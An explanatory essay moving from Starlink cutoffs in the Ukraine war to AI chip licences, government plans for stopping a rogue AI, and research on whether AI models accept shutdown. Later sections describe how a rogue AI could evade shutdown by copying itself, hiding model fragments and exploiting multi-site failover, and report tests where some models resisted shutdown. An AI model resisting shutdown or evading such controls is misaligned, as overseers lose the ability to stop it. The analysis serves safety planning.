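Nine days after the BM-35's flight over Kyiv, Russian terminals turned into "bricks" along almost the entire front, an officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps told Euromaidan Press. In the Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, a deputy battalion commander said Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which the Ukrainians could intercept. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had published detailed footage of its attacks on the highway, stopped giving the locations of its strikes after 4 February. In the Zaporizhzhia area, the Russians launched fewer FPV drones but more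 glide bombs.

The Ukrainians counterattacked while Russian communications were poor. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that they retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they gained more ground than they lost over the last two weeks of the month, for the first time since 2023. However, the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the areas only as contested.

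It is hard to say how much of this was due to Starlink. On 10 February Russia's censor began slowing down Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to send coordinates and share drone video, although the authorities then postponed the restriction in the war zone. Accounts of the damage also differ. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to the defence ministry, wrote on 5 February that Russian command had collapsed, while a soldier in another Ukrainian brigade saw "nothing substantial as of now". Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency, "but not the collapse of command systems". The Kyiv Independent points out that Russia's small, scattered infantry assaults need little internet access. The clearest loss was the ability to steer drones beyond the reach of ordinary radio links and cables.

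### Ten months of substitutes

The Russians replaced Starlink with whatever was available, including Wi-Fi relays, more fibre-optic cable, mobile phone networks and the mesh radios already on some Shahed drones. These links were slower to set up and easier to break. Kitachayev reports that Ukrainian drone pilots attacked soldiers who were installing relay antennas on tall structures.

Russia also had satellite terminals from the state-controlled company Gazprom. Euromaidan Press' *It's ass* (2026), whose title quotes an intercepted Russian opinion of them, reports that the system has only five satellites and that civilian customers use most of its capacity. The satellites are also geostationary, orbiting about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down at the speed of light. The command and the returning video each make that trip, so the pilot sees the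 result of a command almost half a second late. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres in that time. Starlink's satellites are so much lower that distance adds less than a hundredth of a second.

Russian forces could also try to get their terminals onto the whitelist. In February the SSU, Ukraine's security service, detained a couple who had allegedly agreed to register terminals for $30 each. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) lists later cases, including a Kyiv network that allegedly used fake passports to activate 76. In the largest case, in July, the SSU accused a man in Dnipro of registering more than 1,000 in the names of people he had paid. At $30 each, 1,000 registrations would cost $30,000, which is very little for an army. In October the SSU detained an 18-year-old over an attempt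 to activate 148 more, according to 24 Канал's *Хотів активувати 148 терміналів* (2026).

The SSU says it blocked all the terminals registered through the Dnipro scheme, but nobody knows how many others it missed. Stupak had predicted in March that such registrations would not help the Russians much, because SpaceX could see that a terminal was on their side of the front. Yet Russian handlers were still recruiting people seven months later, which suggests that some terminals did work, possibly because a terminal close to the front could belong to either army. Khimich argues that a service which any civilian can buy will never reliably exclude soldiers. That is compatible with Euromaidan Press's judgment in August that the controls had significantly constrained Russian use.

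A Ukrainian commander had expected the Russians to find something similar within one to three months. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that they would need at least half a year to recreate even some of the effects. Russia intends to replace Starlink with the Rassvet satellite network. In September, *Russia's Starlink copycat has failed so far but still threatens Ukraine* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that only 12 of the 32 satellites launched that year had reached a usable orbit. They covered Ukraine for up to 90 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of the time.

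Beskrestnov said in May that continuous coverage would take 200 to 250 satellites. The Institute for the Study of War calculated that Russia, at its recent launch rate, could put up at most 128 in four years, so continuous coverage would take six to eight years. Beskrestnov has since forecast that Rassvet could guide drones within six months to a year, which would require either many more launches or drones that can work with an intermittent connection.

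The Russians understood the problem at once, but countering it has taken at least ten months so far because building and launching satellites is slow. Drone makers facing a jammer, by contrast, could often just change frequency. Meanwhile, the Russians kept attacking with weapons that did not need Starlink, such as fibre-optic drones and glide bombs.

### The same power used against Ukraine

In February an American engineer serving with Azov warned the Ukrainians to rely less on Starlink themselves, because "the shoe might be on the other foot soon enough". On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of the service, at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The next day the cutoff speed fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later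 it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

It is still unclear who ordered this. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which unnamed sources attributed the order to the White House, while a senior official said it did not come from the president. On 15 October, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said service was back to normal, according to Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026). Eight days later, Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026) reported continuing disruption.

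In November, Zelensky said the limits had returned and were making it harder to intercept Russian drones (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). In December, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue. Zelensky said the limit over occupied territory keeps interceptor drones from catching jet-powered Shaheds.

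The change only reduced Ukraine's control over its drones. Its soldiers owned the drones and had registered the terminals, but someone else decided how fast a drone could fly before its pilot lost control of it. The whitelist could not protect them because it only determines which terminals may connect. SpaceX, or anyone able to give it orders, still sets the terms of the connection.

Other Starlink customers noticed the shut-off, and Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, describe armed forces scrambling for alternatives. CEPA, a Washington think tank, advises Ukraine to combine several satellite systems, including IRIS², a network of 348 satellites that the European Union is deploying. The closest existing competitor, OneWeb, has about 600 satellites, but its terminals are bulkier and more expensive than Starlink's.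 Switching will be slow, so SpaceX will probably keep much of its power over these customers for years, even though they now have a strong reason to leave.

### A chip that needs permission

Software companies already sell a small-scale version of supplier shut-off for AI. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work, and the company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes this product and a more ambitious 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license".

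Such a licence could work as follows:

1. The maker builds a small security processor into the chip. It holds a secret key that identifies the chip, and a public key for checking the licensing authority's signature.
2. The authority signs a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date or a maximum amount of computing. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the authority can produce it.
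3. The security processor checks the licence and lets the chip run.
4. Before the licence expires, the owner asks for a new one. The authority can first check who has the chip and what it is doing.
5. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip stops or slows down.

The request has to include a fresh random number, which the authority signs together with the licence. Otherwise, the owner could reuse an old licence. The chip also needs a clock or a counter that its owner cannot turn back.

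An opponent can defeat a stop command by jamming it, but jamming a licence renewal only stops the chip sooner. A rogue AI that cut its data centre off from the authority would therefore run out of permission. The price of this design is that an accidental failure has the same effect. How soon a chip stops depends on how long the licence lasts. Suppose every chip renews at the last moment and the expiry times are evenly spread:

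| Length of licence | Average time until a refused chip stops | Chips stopped by a six-hour failure at the authority, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 25 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.8 |

If owners of one-day licences renew with half a day left, a six-hour failure stops no chips, but a chip that is refused renewal then runs for 18 hours on average instead of 12. A month-long licence may be adequate against smugglers, but it stops chips far too slowly for an emergency.

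### Checking where a chip is

An authority that wants to refuse smuggled chips has to know where they are. One method is to time a chip's reply to a server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key to a computer near the server.

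American legislation has focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check in advanced AI chips before export, starting six months after it became law. It would not require a licence or an off switch. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced software that data-centre operators can use to monitor their chips, including the chips' location. Nvidia said the software only reads data and cannot change how a chip runs. Installing it is voluntary, so a smuggler can leave it out.

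### Objections from the maker and the customer

Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The Strategic Air Command had objected to a destruct command for nuclear missiles on the same grounds. The argument is strong against a simple remote stop command, because one stolen key could stop every chip that accepts it.

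With licences, someone who stole the authority's signing key could keep unauthorised chips running but could not use the key to stop anyone else's. To do that, an attacker would have to disable the licence servers or tamper with the records of who is entitled to a renewal. Backup servers and early renewal reduce the danger from disabled servers. They do nothing about a government that orders the authority to refuse a customer, which is closer to what Reuters' unnamed sources said had happened to Ukraine in October.

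Reber cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for American authorities. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This is better evidence that owners would get around a built-in control than that outsiders would take it over.

An owner has plenty of opportunity to attack the chip, because it is in the owner's building. The owner could, for example, disturb the chip's power supply while it checks a signature, or extract its keys under a microscope. Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology already exist but that, according to the think tank, they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. An attack costing $1,000 a chip would add only about 3 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip. A flaw in the security processor's software would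 be worse, because one program could then unlock every chip of that type.

Starlink terminals are better protected against tampering than AI chips. The investigator Ruslan Leviev told Kolomychenko that Russian soldiers might be able to change a terminal's serial number, but the altered terminal would still need SpaceX's satellites, and SpaceX could block it again. An AI chip does the computing itself, so it needs nothing more from the supplier once its owner has broken the lock.

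On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. China was already developing its own chips, largely because American export controls had shown that it could lose access to foreign ones, and fear of a hidden switch gave it another reason to do so. A compulsory licence would confirm that fear and make domestic chips, which would not need an American licence, more attractive to Chinese companies. To address this, the think tank proposes that countries with access to these chips coordinate so that all the most advanced ones have such mechanisms. China would then have to accept controls on its own products, which seems unlikely while it sees such controls as an American weapon.

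China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010 had already shown that cutting off supply can weaken a supplier's power, because it prompts importers to invest elsewhere. An authority that wants chip licences to work in an emergency therefore has good reason not to use them in trade disputes. Even a restrained authority would lose some customers, because they cannot be sure it will stay restrained. But building a competitive chip industry is probably harder than launching a few hundred satellites, so countries without one may have to accept the licences for a long time.

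The chips already in use would not need a licence. Suppose every new chip required one from next year, and the world's total AI computing power doubled every year while the old chips kept running. The old chips would provide half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and about 3 per cent after five, but their computing power would not fall until owners retired them. A rogue AI that could run on today's chips could still use them five years later, so refusing licences to new chips would not stop it.

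## Plans for attacking the infrastructure an AI runs on

The AI chips already in use will keep running without a licence, so a government that had to stop a rogue AI running on them would need to attack something else they depend on, such as electricity or the network. Some planners are preparing for an emergency in which an AI has escaped everyone's control. Others want states to threaten a rival's data centres to deter it from building an AI it could use to dominate the world. Such a threat gives the rival a reason to protect its data centres, and some kinds of protection would also make an emergency shutdown harder.

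In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer assessed three emergency measures against a rogue AI: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. Vermeer assumed that the rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Those criteria excluded cutting power to particular data centres, isolating parts of a network, missile strikes and microwave weapons, some of which might be enough against an AI that was still in one place.

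### Nuclear explosions in space

Each nuclear pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States (about 8 million square kilometres) would take around 80 explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the air, and the air has to recover before the next pulse can work properly. Nobody knows how long that takes. A rogue AI might use the intervals to copy itself to places not yet hit.

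The plan also assumes that the pulse would disable the machines the AI needed. Ordinary buildings weaken the field, and large data centres may be among the better shielded. Britain tested Window before using it over Hamburg, but nobody can find out what a pulse would do to modern infrastructure without setting one off.

Even a pulse that worked could leave people worse off, since it would probably wreck much of the power grid. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, people would have crippled the computers and communications they needed to fight the AI. The United States would also need enough suitable warheads and missiles, and other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire while those warheads exploded above them. Vermeer points out that without prior agreement, the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

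Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, cutting power to those centres would do far less harm than the pulse.

### Cutting the internet

A rogue AI could use the internet to copy itself and to coordinate the copies. Shutting the internet down would hamper both, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

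One plan is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the large providers that form its backbone all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these providers at the same moment, and many are foreign. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

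Domain names are an easier target. Computers use the domain name system to turn names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers went down, the system would not stop at once, because other servers keep copies of the information, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. A rogue AI could avoid the problem by storing the numerical addresses it needed, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

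Physical disconnection would be harder to evade. It would mean disabling undersea cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, too many to disconnect. But traffic is concentrated, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Satellites and companies' private connections would remain.

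Those remaining connections could be enough for an AI to copy itself and send instructions to its copies. Suppose its model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 13 minutes. A surviving link of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, which is still fast enough for the AI to spread. Short instructions to existing copies would hardly be delayed.

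An internet shutdown would also cut connections that banks, emergency services and industrial control systems depend on. Vermeer thinks that attacks on domain names or routing might be feasible for a time, but that robust physical disconnection probably is not, unless engineers first rebuild the infrastructure to allow it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate.

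### Sending an AI after the rogue

The third option involves two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power on pointless calculations. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to break into computers that the rogue AI already controlled. Vermeer considers it reasonable to assume that they could, because a rogue AI that had spread so widely would presumably have the same skill.

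Keeping control of these programs could be harder. Digital vermin would have to keep modifying themselves to survive, so their makers would ideally build in a way to stop them after the crisis. But the rogue AI might discover the stop command and use it. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to compete with it, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

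Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. In a combined plan, governments might release the tools first, then restrict the internet, and keep the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Shutting down the internet too early would stop the tools from reaching the rogue AI, because both spread over the same network.

### What officials asked for in a mock crisis

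*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran on a crisis of this kind, called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

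Participants found it hard to choose a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for conflict, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Participants in every session wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and they thought the government had little ability to stop the machines and would need help from manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some suggested that off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because an AI that had taken over a machine might also control a software switch.

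Once participants knew they were facing a rogue AI, their ideas for attacking it ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a communication channel with China set up before any crisis. Such exercises can show what officials would ask for, but not whether any of it would work.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, other RAND researchers (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, that developers regularly rehearse their procedures, and that governments consider requiring incident reports. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

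AI companies have since described their own procedures. At OpenAI, an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they have to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. OpenAI eventually wants severe incidents to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Speed could matter, because at 10 gigabits per second the one-terabyte model in the earlier example could leave a data centre in under 15 minutes. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but half of 40 simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials.

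### Threatening a rival's AI project

A state may also want to stop an AI that its owner still controls. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage can deter any state from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

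"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with the only superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and that if the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they expect. A state that expects such an attack has less reason to start the project.

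The possible attacks escalate in steps. Spies first find out what the rival is doing. Saboteurs might then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. The rival could mistake this for bad luck, because training often goes wrong anyway. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

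These plans depend on data centres remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying the largest ones is impractical, partly because the chips produce so much heat. They estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long, so a project that normally takes 18 months would take four and a half to seven and a half years. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

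They still want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that a rival does not mistake an ordinary AI service for a dangerous project. States might also set up "joint off-switches".

### Would the threat work?

Early warning systems can detect a nuclear launch, but AI development gives no equally clear signal. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Even a rival that could see the data centre might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI inside was. Jason Ross Arnold raises the same problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published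 in AI Frontiers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states could object specifically to many AI systems designing their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They add that a threat can deter without defining exactly what would trigger it. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet no one has taken down its power grid.

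Inspections would show more clearly what a rival is doing, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular, because a state must know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, but needs that threat to obtain inspections. Spying could provide a starting point, although it might not distinguish AI that designs its successors alone from AI that speeds up human researchers.

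Sabotage might also only delay an AI project. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can move training elsewhere, rebuild destroyed data centres, or spread the work over many sites. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack permanently removed 11 per cent of an AI project's chips, a 12-month training run would take about six weeks longer.

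Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Protecting a project would divert money and time from research, and a state that refused inspections while fortifying its data centres would reveal its intentions. This is a plausible case for delay, but conceding that a determined state could still succeed weakens the deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. That gives a state little reason to abandon a project that might survive sabotage.

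To make the threat frightening enough, an attacker might have to hit targets unrelated to AI, which could start a war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race for superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of responses at least makes misunderstandings less likely. That may be true of the lower steps, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would be an act of war even if the two governments had agreed in advance to include it on the ladder.

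Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the damage a rival can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it is close to the opposite of the vulnerability MAIM depends on.

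### Data centres hit in 2026

Iran has since shown that an attacker can disable a data centre without advanced missiles. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said six months later that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also reports permanent losses in both countries.

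In July, Iran's state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data center in Bahrain. But Amazon had been moving its operations elsewhere since early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). Even if the claim is true, the missiles probably interrupted few operations.

These were commercial cloud services, so the strikes did not test whether a threat can deter an AI project. They support Hendrycks and colleagues' view that data centres are easy to damage, and also their critics' view that computing work can be moved elsewhere. A developer with a copy of its model in another country would lose the building and the chips but not the model. Replacing thousands of advanced chips could still take months. That would delay a project that needed them all to train a larger model, but it would matter less to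 a rogue AI that needed only enough chips to keep running.

The attacks also gave the Emirates a reason to harden their data centres, and they are considering underground ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortification combined with a refusal of inspections as a sign of hostile intent, but a country that Iranian drones have just attacked has a much simpler reason to build underground, and a rival could easily mistake its motive.

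### Protection from a rival and the owner's switch

Hardening a data centre against missiles does not have to make it harder for the owner to switch off. A state could move one into a bunker and install a hand-operated switch that cuts all power to the chips, and the bunker would not stop the switch from working. To be reliable, the switch must sit between the chips and every power source, including batteries and generators. It must also work without software, which the AI might control, and someone must be able to reach it.

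Other ways of protecting an AI from attack would cause the owner more trouble.

| Protection | What it does against a rival | What it does to the owner's shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker | Blocks missiles and drones | Nothing, if the switch is inside and staff can reach it |
| On-site power | Defeats attacks on the grid | Cutting the grid supply no longer works |
| No outside network connection | Blocks most remote cyberattacks | Rules out remote commands but not a local switch |
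| Many sites | Limits the damage from one strike | Staff have to act at every site |
| Automatic transfer to another site | Keeps the AI running after a strike | Switching off one site may only move the AI |

Dispersal and automatic transfer create the clearest conflict, because software that moves an AI away from a failed site works the same way whether a missile or the owner caused the failure. Suppose the AI can keep running at any one of 20 sites, and the staff at each have a 95 per cent chance of cutting the power in time. If these chances are independent, the staff at all 20 sites will succeed about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). Owners could reduce the problem by requiring human approval for transfers, but the AI would then take longer to recover from a real attack.

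A bunker leaves other countries with fewer ways to stop the AI from outside if the staff cannot reach the switch or their government refuses to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable partly for this reason. Their plan protects the world against an owner who has lost control or is acting recklessly, whereas a local switch helps only if the owner is willing and able to use it. But the same vulnerability lets an enemy destroy an AI that is working as intended, so few governments are likely to accept it for long, especially after the attacks on AWS.

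### Building the switch in advance

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that all large power plants and distribution networks have a rapid shutdown that people control physically and that no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity on site. Robots would stop unless they regularly received permission from a system under human control, much like AI chips with expiring licences.

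Switches that must be operated by hand on site partly address the Strategic Air Command's old fear that an enemy could misuse destruct commands, because the enemy would have to get someone into each building. They also make a legitimate shutdown slower and harder to coordinate, which matters most if the AI runs at many sites.

Gruetzemacher also proposes making some shutdowns automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they leave their safe operating range. Similar circuit breakers could stop groups of AI systems that were interacting too quickly for people to follow. If someone tampered with a breaker, it should disconnect the system. An attacker could therefore cause a shutdown by tampering with a breaker, just as an attacker can bring down a drone that lands when it loses its signal. The risk may be acceptable for one data centre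 but much less so for a national power grid.

Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an AI that is actively resisting with deliberate steps of increasing severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next could shut down computing and network infrastructure over a wider area. The most severe would cut off power and production on a large scale, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would allow a step only if the threat was at least roughly as harmful as the step. This rule favours acting while a capable AI still depends on a few known machines.

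Turning the power back on would be dangerous too. A rogue AI might have hidden its model in pieces on many people's devices, along with a small program that would monitor the news and restart the model once the emergency measures ended. Gruetzemacher therefore wants to keep the restrictions in place until investigators have removed the threat, and to restart data centres in a limited safe mode. A longer shutdown would itself do more harm.

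Officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it, so Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing backup supplies of food, medicine and power. These would protect people during a shutdown without making the data centres harder to switch off. Giving data centres their own power lines, with a manual switch on each, would also help, because staff could then cut power to the chips without cutting it to the nearest hospital.

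## Whether an AI model accepts being switched off

A manual switch on a data centre's power line works whatever the AI inside is computing, as long as someone can reach the switch. In all the earlier cases, people rather than the machine worked out how to keep it from being stopped. A jammed drone follows a rule that its maker wrote before launch, and the Conficker worm got past blocked domain names only when its developers released a new version. A capable AI model may be different because it can consider, while it works, that somebody might stop it. If being stopped would prevent the result it is working towards, its reasoning may favour avoiding the stop, even though nobody designed it to.

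Operators often stop an AI agent by telling it to stop. They can also end the program or cut the power, neither of which requires the model's cooperation. But the more access a model has to the systems around it, the less its operators can rely on even those methods.

### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would help a machine achieve almost any goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

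An AI model could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds at most 95 per cent of the time. Disabling the switch removes that risk, so a robot that always picks the action with the best expected result will disable it. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal.

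The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in this argument. First, a machine may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Whether it avoids shutdown depends on what all its goals are and how much each one counts. Second, to show that AI threatens humanity's survival, the argument must also cover cases in which staying on would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, including fetching coffee for people.

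In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved mathematically that, under six conditions, an agent that expects a better outcome from staying on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out how a request to shut down might affect the agent. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner says so. A request to stop also gives a machine information, since the person making it has probably noticed something wrong.

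### A reason to defer

The off-switch game shows how that information can give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action and can take it at once, tell a person and wait for a decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It aims only to benefit the person but is unsure how much the action would benefit them.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

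0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the harmful one:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is worth 2 more, so the robot keeps the switch to serve its own aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot that is uncertain whether an action will turn out good or bad does best by deferring to a person who judges correctly.

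People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, the value of deferring is:

9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e

This exceeds 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. False alarms account for most of the loss. A person who stops more than 22 per cent of good actions makes deferring worse than acting, even if they stop every harmful one. But a person who never stops a good action and misses some harmful ones is still worth deferring to, because the robot acting alone would let all the harmful ones through. If someone presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing from it and has no reason to keep the switch.

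The robot's confidence matters as well. The table keeps the same two outcomes and changes only how likely the robot thinks harm is.

| Chance of harm, per cent | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being better, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 7 | 46 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2 |

A robot that is 99.9 per cent sure its action is harmless should defer only to someone who errs less than about once in 500 decisions. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 30 per cent makes the same calculation, and will ignore people who could have corrected it.

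Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might do better by disabling the switch first, learning more, and deciding for itself.

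The largest doubt is whether real models resemble this robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind the robot: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Developers train today's models on text and feedback, and nothing guarantees that these models meet even the first principle. The game therefore shows that a machine could have a reason to accept shutdown, but not that any existing model has that reason.

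### What the tests establish

In the study that Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some of thirteen leading models often did not comply when a shutdown would have interrupted their task. Thorstad does not dispute that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. Thorstad disputes that this shows future models will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

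Thorstad gives four reasons for doubting that step. Nothing in the tests could have caused serious harm. The tests came from a single study of one kind of task. When the researchers explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown, the problem remained large in only one of the thirteen. When researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still, the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested.

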